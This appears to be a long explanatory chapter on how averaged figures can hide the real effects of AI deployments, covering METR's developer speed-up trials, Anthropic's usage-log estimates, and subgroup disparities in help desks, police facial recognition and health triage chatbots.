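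## Check which people and tasks lie behind a claimed speed-up

When AI helps people with their work instead of taking it over, the usual published figure is a speed-up, meaning how much less time the work takes with AI. This figure is an average, so it depends on which tasks and workers the analyst included and how the analyst averaged them.

### How to average a speed-up

Suppose an employee has ten tasks. Nine take 10 minutes each without AI and 2 minutes with it. The tenth takes 300 minutes without AI and 330 with it, because she has to find and fix the AI's mistakes.

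| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up per task | (9 × 5 + 0.91) ÷ 10 | 4.6 times as fast |
| Geometric mean of the speed-ups | Tenth root of 5⁹ × 0.91 | 4.2 times as fast |
| Average share of time saved per task | (9 × 80% − 10%) ÷ 10 | 71% saved |
| Total time | 390 minutes ÷ 348 minutes | 1.1 times as fast |

The first three methods give a 10-minute task as much weight as a 300-minute one. The last weights each task by its length and shows that the employee saved 42 minutes, which is the figure a manager needs for planning staff hours. If the ten tasks belong to ten customers, each waiting for an answer, the manager should also know that nine wait 8 minutes less and one waits 30 minutes longer.

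The simple average of speed-ups can also show a gain when total time hasn't changed. Suppose AI cuts one task from 60 minutes to 30 and lengthens another from 30 minutes to 60, so the total stays at 90. The average speed-up is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 1.25, which a company could advertise as "25% faster". The average ratio of new time to old is (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2, also 1.25, which a critic could report as "25% slower". The geometric mean is exactly 1 in both cases, but it still ignores how long the tasks are.

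### METR's trials with programmers

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has carefully measured programmers' speed. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most taking an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why METR does not trust its results. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates, in which a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

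| Group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers are the better comparison with 2025, because the new ones came from a more varied set of projects. But the 10 who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

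The main problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. More of them refused to join the trial because it would have made them do half their work without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

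If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial's result is almost certainly biased against AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. AI saves 22% of the time over all ten tasks, but if the developer holds back the last two, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

Unfinished tasks have the same effect. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the slowest manual tasks, the remaining ones make manual work look quicker than it is. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit for these developers. It also reports problems whose effect on the estimate is harder to judge. Developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their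 time hard to record, and some said that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI.

Critics can misuse the first trial much as a vendor can misuse a good month. The trial found a 19% slowdown among 16 experts who knew their own code very well and used tools from early 2025. That result is sound for them but a poor estimate for a company whose staff use late-2026 agents on unfamiliar code.

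METR released the data, and a pseudonymous blogger went looking for differences hidden by the average. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, describes what METR's method appears to be, which is a regression on the logarithm of time:

log(time taken) = a + b × log(developer's estimate without AI) + c × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0)

The percentage change is e^c − 1, so a c of about −0.2 means 18% less time. Like the geometric mean, taking logarithms treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite and gives each task the same weight. Most tasks in the first trial took an hour or two, so the equal weighting probably mattered far less there than it does for the ten invented tasks.

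TFD found a time saving of 6% over the whole second trial, with 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The highest of its 57 estimates for individual developers was 25%. The larger gains on tasks where people expected AI to help most support METR's suspicion, because those are the kind of tasks they held back. But the evidence is weak, because TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, favouring values that made the gap larger. The 25% is also partly luck, since it is the highest of so many estimates. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best of those observed, which raised the overall saving to 20%. As TFD says, this is a guess at how much selection could matter, not a correction for it.

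One remedy is to give everybody the same task, so that nobody can hold tasks back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for training an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

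Both groups had AI, so the 1.8 compares the newer model with the older one and is not the gain over working without AI. It also comes from a single task, probably one well suited to AI, because a script's running time is easy to measure and the model can keep trying until the time improves. Fixing the task removes one kind of selection but makes the mix of tasks very narrow.

### Estimates from usage logs

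Trials are slow and expensive, so AI companies often estimate speed-ups from records of how people use their products. People bring chatbots the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, whereas the developers in METR's study withheld those tasks.

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) sampled 100,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. A Claude model estimated how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the estimated time saving was about 80%, ranging from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

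Claude's estimates of how long 1,000 real software tasks took had a correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Overestimating how long a task takes by hand inflates the estimated time saved, and averages that count every conversation equally give short tasks a lot of influence.

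Anthropic acknowledges that the method misses time people spend after the chat, such as checking or fixing the answer, and that people probably choose tasks where they expect Claude to be useful. Earlier randomised trials of AI tools in various kinds of work found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss. Some of those trials tested older models, so selection and uncounted time may not explain the whole difference.

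The method also requires a measure of whether Claude did the task properly. In January 2026, Anthropic began using Claude to judge each conversation's success and features such as task complexity for its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use its models. According to Anthropic, the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company roughly halved its forecast of productivity growth once it took failures into account.

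In an invented example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 with a chatbot, a saving of 80%. If the chatbot fails four times in ten and the person then does the task by hand, the average time is 12 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 minutes, and the saving is 40%. Long tasks have the biggest potential savings in minutes but are also the most likely to fail, so using one average success rate for all tasks would still overstate the savings on long ones.

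The mix of users changes as well. The March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026), used conversations from one week in February. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the edition found that people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded more often than newer users. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of task, the model and the country. People may well get better with practice, but the gap could also arise because less successful users leave. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, an average of 70%. If half of the second group leave within six months, the average among those who stay is 73%, even if nobody has improved. To separate learning from departures, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time and count those who leave.

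The main text of the latest edition, from June 2026, gives no new estimate of time saved. Instead, Anthropic (2026) surveyed users, and 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. The researchers linked about 9,700 replies to usage records and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, which removes most people who tried Claude and found it useless. About 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The results describe regular users of Claude, so a company should not expect 86% of its own staff to report gains in speed.

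### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) studied 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work, and METR measured the time actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed something. The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

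The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The language model tended to estimate longer times than people did and to count a task as successful if the user left without complaint, the same problem the help desk had with silent customers. The person with the highest figure averaged more than two agents running at once, while the others rarely ran that many.

The staff had also used Claude Code for things they would otherwise never have bothered with. In one person's sample, 3.5 of 8 pieces of work were of that kind, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all 8 by hand. If the logged speed-up is 4 times and that 47% of the work is worth nothing, the useful speed-up is about 2.1 times. The extra work is presumably worth something, so the useful speed-up lies between 2.1 and 4 times.

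The same gap appears when only part of the job gets faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of the day coding with Claude, at 4 times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the overall speed-up is 2.5 times. If the researcher also spent four hours on each before AI, the old day's work would take 1 + 4 = 5 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.6 times. The first calculation uses the new mix of tasks, which includes four times as much code as before, and the second uses the old mix. Both calculations are valid, but a company that quotes 2.5 assumes that all the extra code is worth as much as the code it would have written anyway.

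When asked about both, people report larger gains in speed than in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and self-reports can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed.

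Anthropic's figures on its own programmers raise the same question on a larger scale. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, tries to work out what this means for research. If output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, and coding used to take a share β of the time, a standard economic formula gives

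gain in output = (gain in code)^β

With half the time spent on coding, Kwa's estimate is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. It barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. It changes more if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers' finished changes were about 1.8 times as long with AI, though with a wide margin of error. If that held at Anthropic, the true increase in code would be about 4.4 times instead of 8, and Kwa's estimate would fall to about 2.

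The average also depends on who counts as a contributor, and Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If people who seldom write code stopped, the average would rise without any programmer doing more. If sales staff began to write a few lines with Claude, the average would fall, although the company would be producing more code. Kwa doubts that either effect explains much of the increase. That seems right for an eightfold increase, but a smaller change could easily come from changes in who contributes alone.

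### Gains and losses among workers

An average can also mix workers who gain a lot with others who gain little or do worse. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (working paper 2023, journal article 2025). It studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents decided whether to use them.

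Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour in the published version, or 14% in the working paper. In the working paper, novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while experienced and highly skilled agents gained very little. In the published version, the most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A chart of average productivity would not show that some customers got worse service.

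One plausible reason is that the assistant had learned the best agents' habits from past chats. Its suggestions could help beginners adopt those habits but would help the best agents little. A top agent who accepts a quick suggestion may send a worse reply than she would have written herself.

The 14% average therefore depends on that company's mix of staff. If novices and low-skilled agents gained 34% and everyone else gained nothing, a 14% average would mean that the first group did about two-fifths of the work. At a call centre where that group does a tenth of the work, the same assistant would raise output by about 3%. A call centre with many new recruits might gain more than 14%.

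The assistant was introduced in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with similar agents who did not have it yet. This is a reasonable comparison, though the study was not a randomised trial. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because when the software went down, those who had been using it still did better than before they had it.

### When AI changes the workers' skill

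That result matters because AI might instead erode skill, as it does in the Simpson reversal modelled in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*.

In the model, a worker's input is the sum of effort and the combined contribution of skill and AI. Effort is tiring, so workers add only enough to reach a target, beyond which more input isn't worth the trouble. Better AI therefore reduces effort. But people learn through effort, and skill fades at a steady rate, so if AI reduces effort enough, fewer beginners become experts.

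In an invented case that follows these rules, the target input is 10 units. Beginners have a skill of 0 and experts a skill of 20, and the AI's contribution is added to skill. Output equals input up to 10 and rises by half a unit for each further unit of input. A beginner's chance of becoming an expert, relative to an expert's chance of becoming a beginner again, is 0.1 + 0.14 × the beginner's effort.

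| AI's contribution | Beginner's effort | Beginner's output | Expert's output | Share of experts in the long run | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 15 | 60% | 13.0 |
| 4 units | 6 | 10 | 17 | 48% | 13.4 |
| 10 units | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9% | 10.9 |

No group's output falls across its row as the AI improves, and experts produce a third more. The modest AI raises average output, but the strong AI lowers it to 10.9, below the 13.0 produced without AI, because hardly anyone becomes an expert any more.

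The paper proves that such a decline occurs only if learning responds strongly to effort, compared with what AI adds to output, and skills fade quickly. The decline is therefore unlikely for basic skills that people rarely lose, and it does not occur if people improve at the same rate however hard they try. New and advanced skills are more at risk. The paper cites a randomised trial in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding, but those who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand did keep learning.

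None of this shows that AI has lowered any real company's output. The call-centre agents seem to have learned from their assistant, while the Polish endoscopists may have lost some skill. A deployer can find out whether its own staff are gaining or losing skill by having them do a few tasks without AI every few months, and by tracking output for the whole workforce, including new recruits, as well as for each level of experience.

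### Pupils who used the software as recommended

A reported speed-up at work usually covers everyone who did the tasks, but education companies often report results only for pupils who used a product enough. Laurence Holt's article *The 5 Percent Problem* (*Education Next*, 2024) reviews studies of online mathematics programs such as Khan Academy. These programs adapt the exercises to each pupil, though most of them predate chatbots. The studies reported gains for pupils who used the software as recommended (0.26 standard deviations for Khan Academy, a good result for a school product), but only about 5% of pupils had used it that much.

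If the other 95% gained nothing, the average gain for all pupils was 0.05 × 0.26, or 0.013 standard deviations, which is too small for a teacher to notice. Some of the other pupils probably learned something from lighter use, so the real average may be higher.

The 5% also tended to be pupils who were already doing well and came from better-off families. Such pupils often make faster progress whatever they use. Researchers can compare them with others who had similar test scores, but can't easily match them on motivation or help from parents, so these differences may explain part of the 0.26. A school that buys the program to help pupils who have fallen behind would be relying on evidence mostly about pupils who were already doing well.

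The result for recommended use still helps show whether the program can work for a pupil who sticks with it. A school deciding whether to pay for the program needs the result for every pupil who received a login, preferably from a trial that gave the program to some classes at random and counted everyone in them. That result can understate how much the program could help, because the average effect will be close to zero if teachers never set aside time for it.

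## Find out which groups are worse off

Online mathematics programs helped some pupils a great deal and most of them hardly at all, and one average could not show which. To find out who lost when a deployer brings in an AI system, an analyst has to look at the groups, in this order:

1. Choose the groups before seeing any results, first by difficulty of case, then by vulnerability, then by the two combined.
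2. Compare each group with its own result before the AI.
3. Compare the groups with one another over the same period.
4. Report the worst group's result and its number of cases beside the average.

Analysts have to choose the groups before they see the results, because anyone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a set that makes the results look good. Combinations of groups matter too. Suppose a help desk handles 1,000 cases a month, with the same mix before and after it introduces AI, and counts customers as "vulnerable" if they have said they need extra help, for instance because of a disability.

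| | Cases a month | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, other customer | 640 | 90% | 95% |
| Easy case, vulnerable customer | 160 | 90% | 95% |
| Hard case, other customer | 160 | 75% | 80% |
| Hard case, vulnerable customer | 40 | 80% | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |

Overall success rose from 76% to 78% on hard cases and from 88% to 90% for vulnerable customers. But it fell for vulnerable customers with hard cases, which can be seen only by looking at that group separately. Perhaps the staff used to spend longer with vulnerable customers whose problems were complicated, and the AI treats everyone alike.

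Comparing groups with each other shows different problems from comparing each group with its own past results. Someone who looked only at the later month would see vulnerable customers ten points behind others on hard cases and might assume they always had been, when they used to be five points ahead. Someone who looked only at changes over time would miss a group that the AI serves just as badly as the staff did. The result for the worst-served group fell from 75% to 70%, and a different group is now the worst served.

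The deployer should report each group's rate and not only the gaps between groups, since a gap can close because the better-served group's results got worse. The deployer should also count each case in the group where it started, even if the AI passed it to staff. Jones and colleagues found that letting a model decline uncertain cases can widen the gaps.

### Small groups and many comparisons

Of the 40 hard cases from vulnerable customers, 12 (30%) failed. The 95% interval for that failure rate runs from about 18% to 45%, which includes the old rate of 20%, so one month of data isn't enough to show that the rate changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, the desk would need about 290 cases from each period, or about seven months of cases from before the AI was introduced and seven from after.

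Few deployers will wait that long while a service may be failing people. They can review every case from the small group and only a sample from the large ones, pool several months, or merge similar groups if they decide on the merger in advance. With 40 cases, a test would probably find no significant difference even if the failure rate had risen by half, so that result doesn't show that the group is fine.

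Testing many groups can produce false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Chance also tends to make the worst-looking group appear worse than it is. If 20 groups of 40 cases all had a true failure rate of 20%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 32%.

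The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 groups is tested at 0.25%. This reduces false alarms but makes real harm in small groups even harder to detect. A deployer with a steady flow of cases can do better by treating the first month's worst group as only suspected of being worse off, then testing just that group on cases from the following months. That is a single comparison, so it needs no correction.

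Statisticians also use methods that pull each small group's estimate towards the overall average, which makes rankings steadier. These methods also pull up the estimate for a small group that really is doing badly, so the raw counts should appear alongside the adjusted estimates.

### Fairness training that helped on average

Both problems appear in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, the study in which training against gender bias looked harmless until the researchers separated the questions by context. They tested three small open models from 2023 and 2024 on multiple-choice questions about people. In half the questions the text gives too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". In the other half the text makes the answer clear. For questions about physical appearance, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

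| Model | All questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

A model that became more likely to name a person would produce this pattern, because its score would rise on questions where the text supports an answer and fall on questions where it doesn't. The overall gain depends on the benchmark's even split between the two kinds of question. For Llama, it would become a loss if more than about 59% of the questions were ambiguous, and nobody knows whether a real deployment would have the benchmark's mix. The benchmark marks any named person as wrong on an ambiguous question, so the lower score there doesn't show that the models chose the stereotyped person more often.

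The researchers ran about 30 such comparisons on ambiguous questions, ten attributes in each of three models. With a Bonferroni correction, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0017 to count as significant. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. The decline on physical appearance meets this threshold in all three models. Llama's declines on sexual orientation (5.6 points, p = 0.003) and disability (4.0 points, p = 0.011) do not, and neither attribute showed a significant decline in the other two models. The evidence on physical appearance is therefore much stronger than the rest. The Qwen row needs some caution because the same set of results lists a p-value of 1.611, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

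### Attributes nobody recorded

Most deployers can't run these comparisons because they never asked customers about disability, ethnicity or income. The Social Security telephone figures, for example, had no breakdown by age or disability.

Deployers without data on group membership often infer it from a proxy, such as surname and postcode for ethnicity, or screen reader use for disability. Proxies mislabel some people, which usually makes the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers belong to a minority, and the service succeeds for 70% of them and 90% of everyone else. A proxy correctly labels 80 of the 100 as minority customers, and wrongly labels 90 of the other 900 as such. The group labelled as the minority then has 170 people and a success rate of 80.6%, against 89.5% for the rest. The measured gap is about 9 points, while the true gap is 20. If the deployer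 measures the proxy's error rates on a sample of people who stated their own group, it can use those rates to estimate the true gap.

Asking people directly gives better labels but fewer of them, and people the service failed may have left before the survey arrived. Linking the records to another source, such as a benefits register, avoids that bias if the deployer can do it lawfully and the matching doesn't leave anyone out. People who move often or whose names have unusual spellings are the hardest to match, so linking can drop the customers the analyst wanted to find.

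Some groups are not labelled in any records. The worst-served patients in the cardiomegaly study were in such a group, which only an algorithm found. An easy way to start looking for these groups is to read a sample of failures and ask frontline staff what the failures have in common. Any pattern found this way is a hypothesis to test on new cases.

### Police searches of custody photographs

Police facial recognition in Britain has unusually good subgroup data because the police and the government commission tests from the national measurement institute. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, and the software returns the most similar custody photographs.

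The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the facial recognition software used with the Police National Database. It used 401 volunteers from the police cadets and agencies for actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody photographs split equally among Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer had no photograph in the database, so any match was false. The software scores how similar each pair of faces is and returns matches that score above a threshold.

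| Group of volunteers | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |

The 2.7% average hides the gap between ethnic groups, and the 5.5% rate for Black volunteers hides a gap between men and women. An analyst who compared only ethnic groups would have missed the worst-served group. The direction of the gaps is more reliable than the ratios. Dividing 5.5% by 0.04% suggests that Black volunteers were almost 140 times as likely as White volunteers to get a false match, but the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself because one volunteer accounted for every false match among White volunteers.

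At the stricter threshold of 0.9, the test produced no false matches, but the software missed about 8% of the people who were in the database, including 17% of the Black men. This trade-off mattered to the police. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

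A false match in a retrospective search puts at risk the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the person in the submitted picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity, so how many innocent people from each group come up depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The laboratory reweighted its searches to match national arrest figures and worked out who would then be the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.7. The first column here comes from the arrest counts it used.

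| Group | Share of searches, if they follow arrests | Share of top false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |

With equal numbers of searches from all six groups, Black women would have been 37% of the false candidates instead of 9%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searched faces can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does, which is true of the shares of false candidates. But the algorithm is still biased. Black women's share of the false candidates is about nine times their share of the searches, while White men's is less than half of theirs. A police force that published only the 9% figure would look better than one that published both columns.

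The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to its statement in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) makes the slightly narrower claim that the new algorithm has settings at which performance shows no significant demographic variation. Much therefore depends on whether police use those settings.

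Data that exists can also fail to reach the people who need it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the algorithm's bias only a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A year later, the police inspectorate still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead and needs follow-up before they act on it. Human review protects people less than it seems to if the reviewers don't know this. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*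 (2026), the Home Office announced plans for an independent watchdog.

### Live cameras and the 0.0003%

Live facial recognition cameras compare every passing face with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives a false-alert rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, or ten people among more than three million faces scanned. Officers stopped six of the ten, each for under five minutes, and arrested none. The press release leaves out the ethnic breakdown, but BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* cites the force's full report, which shows that eight of the ten were Black.

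The published rate divides false alerts by everyone who walked past, nearly all of whom had no real chance of triggering an alert. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077, so about one in 208 was false. That is still a good result, but it is about 1,600 times the published rate.

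The force said that the figure of eight out of ten false alerts was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but if the true share of Black people among false alerts were below 44%, eight or more out of ten would happen less than 2.5% of the time. So chance is a poor explanation unless about 44% or more of the faces scanned were Black. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black, though the cameras may stand in places with many more Black passers-by than the city as a whole. If one in five of the faces scanned were Black, the false-alert rate for Black people was 16 times the rate for everyone else.

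The imbalance in false alerts could come from the watchlist as well as from bias in the algorithm. If the watchlist contains many Black people, each Black passer-by is compared with more similar faces, so false alerts rise for them even if the software treats every pair of faces equally well. The effect on passers-by is the same either way, but the remedy is different. The absolute harm is small so far, though even a short stop can be unpleasant. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified in 2024, called his stop "intimidating" and "aggressive".

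The threshold also matters. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the software for the Met, and Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or White ones got false matches. POST gives the Met's setting as 0.6, just above the range where the laboratory could detect a gap.

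The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how much a finding of "not statistically significant" can depend on the number of errors. The laboratory tested another company's live system on the same 401 volunteers, who had each walked past police cameras about ten times.

| Threshold | False alerts | Volunteers affected | White volunteers affected | Laboratory's finding on the gap |
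|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Not significant |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 0 | Significant |

White people made up 168 of the 401 volunteers. If false alerts struck volunteers at random, a group of three people affected would include no White person about 20% of the time, and a group of ten would include none about 0.4% of the time. The laboratory rates the system "equitable" at 55 but says three people are too few to reveal a difference. A reader who saw only the rating could easily take it as evidence that the groups fare equally. When errors are rare, testing at a laxer threshold, as the laboratory did, helps by producing enough errors to show which groups have more of them.

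The laboratory's other criterion is an absolute limit on the rate of false alerts, for which guidance suggests a ceiling of one in 1,000. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expects false alerts for 0.267% of Black women who pass, so it rates the system not equitable. With 1,800 faces, the expected rate falls to 0.027% and the rating changes to equitable, although the ratio between the groups is the same. Ignoring tiny risks is reasonable for a single deployment, but the lower rate would still mean about 27 false alerts for every 100,000 Black women who pass.

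In the same test, a composition effect raised one group's recognition rate. Black men had the highest rate, 94%, and White men the lowest, 86%. Part of this gap arose because more of the Black volunteers came on 28 July 2022, when the cameras recognised 93% of volunteers, than on the other days, when the rate was as low as 84%.

### Health chatbots at the extremes

For a chatbot that advises people whether to see a doctor, the important division is by urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex to get 960 answers. The tool did best on moderately urgent cases and worst on the least and most urgent ones. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke,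 but it underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. For example, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two for a dangerous complication of diabetes.

An overall accuracy rate could hide this almost completely. If one question in 50 came from someone with an emergency, and the tool misjudged 52% of those questions and got everything else right, its accuracy would be about 99%. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their confidence intervals were too wide to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

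The 52% comes from clinicians' test cases, some of them deliberately difficult, so it isn't the share of real emergencies that the tool misses. The test format may also have made the tool look worse. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues (2026) reran some of the scenarios on models from OpenAI and other companies. Some models that failed when they had to pick one of four letters gave the right advice when they could answer in their own words. This makes the 52% a less reliable estimate, but there is still good reason to report emergencies separately.

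### The best model on average at a new hospital

Hospitals usually buy the AI system with the best average performance, assuming that the ranking will hold for their own patients. Earlier work had found that models that do better on the kind of data they were trained on also tend to do better on new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen et al., NeurIPS 2025) tests this assumption with an algorithm that searches the new data for cases where the ranking reverses. Across the paper's datasets, which included chest X-rays, the best model on average could be the worst one for between 6% and 75% of the new data.

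Suppose model A is right for 85% of 1,000 patients at the new hospital and model B for 80%. In one group of 200 of these patients, A may be right for only 50% and B for 70%, while among the other 800, A is right for about 94% and B for about 83%. This can happen when A relies on a misleading cue from the first hospital, such as a mark that staff there put on the X-rays of sicker patients.

The algorithm looks for the cases that reverse the ranking most clearly, so the 75% is an extreme that a hospital should not expect to see. The "worst" model is only the worst of those compared and may still be good. The search also needs correct answers for the new hospital's patients. A practical step for a buyer is to run two or three candidate systems on a few hundred of its own past cases and compare them group by group.

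### Whether a gap means the model is unfair

In all these comparisons, a difference between groups counts as a warning. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups, and that a model that performs equally well across groups can still be unfair.

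Suppose a model is given every patient's true risk of an illness and predicts illness whenever the risk is above 50%. In group A, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, so the model is right 90% of the time. In group B, half have a 10% risk and half have a 60% risk, so the model is right for 90% of the first half and 60% of the second, or 75% overall. No model could do better for group B with the same information. The 15-point gap arises because group B has more borderline patients, and the available tests can't predict more precisely which of them are ill.

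Equal results across groups can mislead when the measure is less accurate for some groups than others. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted future health costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost less than White patients with the same illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so at any given score they were sicker. Breaking down the accuracy of the cost predictions by race would not have revealed this problem.

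To interpret a gap, Pfohl and colleagues recommend a form of standardisation. The analyst picks a control variable V, reweights the whole population to have the group's distribution of V, and subtracts:

unexplained gap = the group's average result − the whole population's average result at the group's mix of V

In the example, V could be the model's risk score. Reweighting the whole population to group B's mix of 10% and 60% scores also gives 75%, so the unexplained gap is zero. The right V depends on why the groups differ.

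| How the groups differ | Control for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| They have different characteristics, such as age, but the same characteristics carry the same risk | The characteristics | If the model uses group membership, it must be the best possible one |
| The illness is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it | The true outcome | The model must not use group membership |
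| Anything else, such as the same symptoms meaning a different risk | The model's risk score | The model must be the best possible for every group |

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. Recorded characteristics explained much of the difference between ethnic groups when the model predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who has public health insurance. In the insurance case, telling the model a person's ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group. A gap that remains after controlling for recorded characteristics is a reason to look for something the model lacks.

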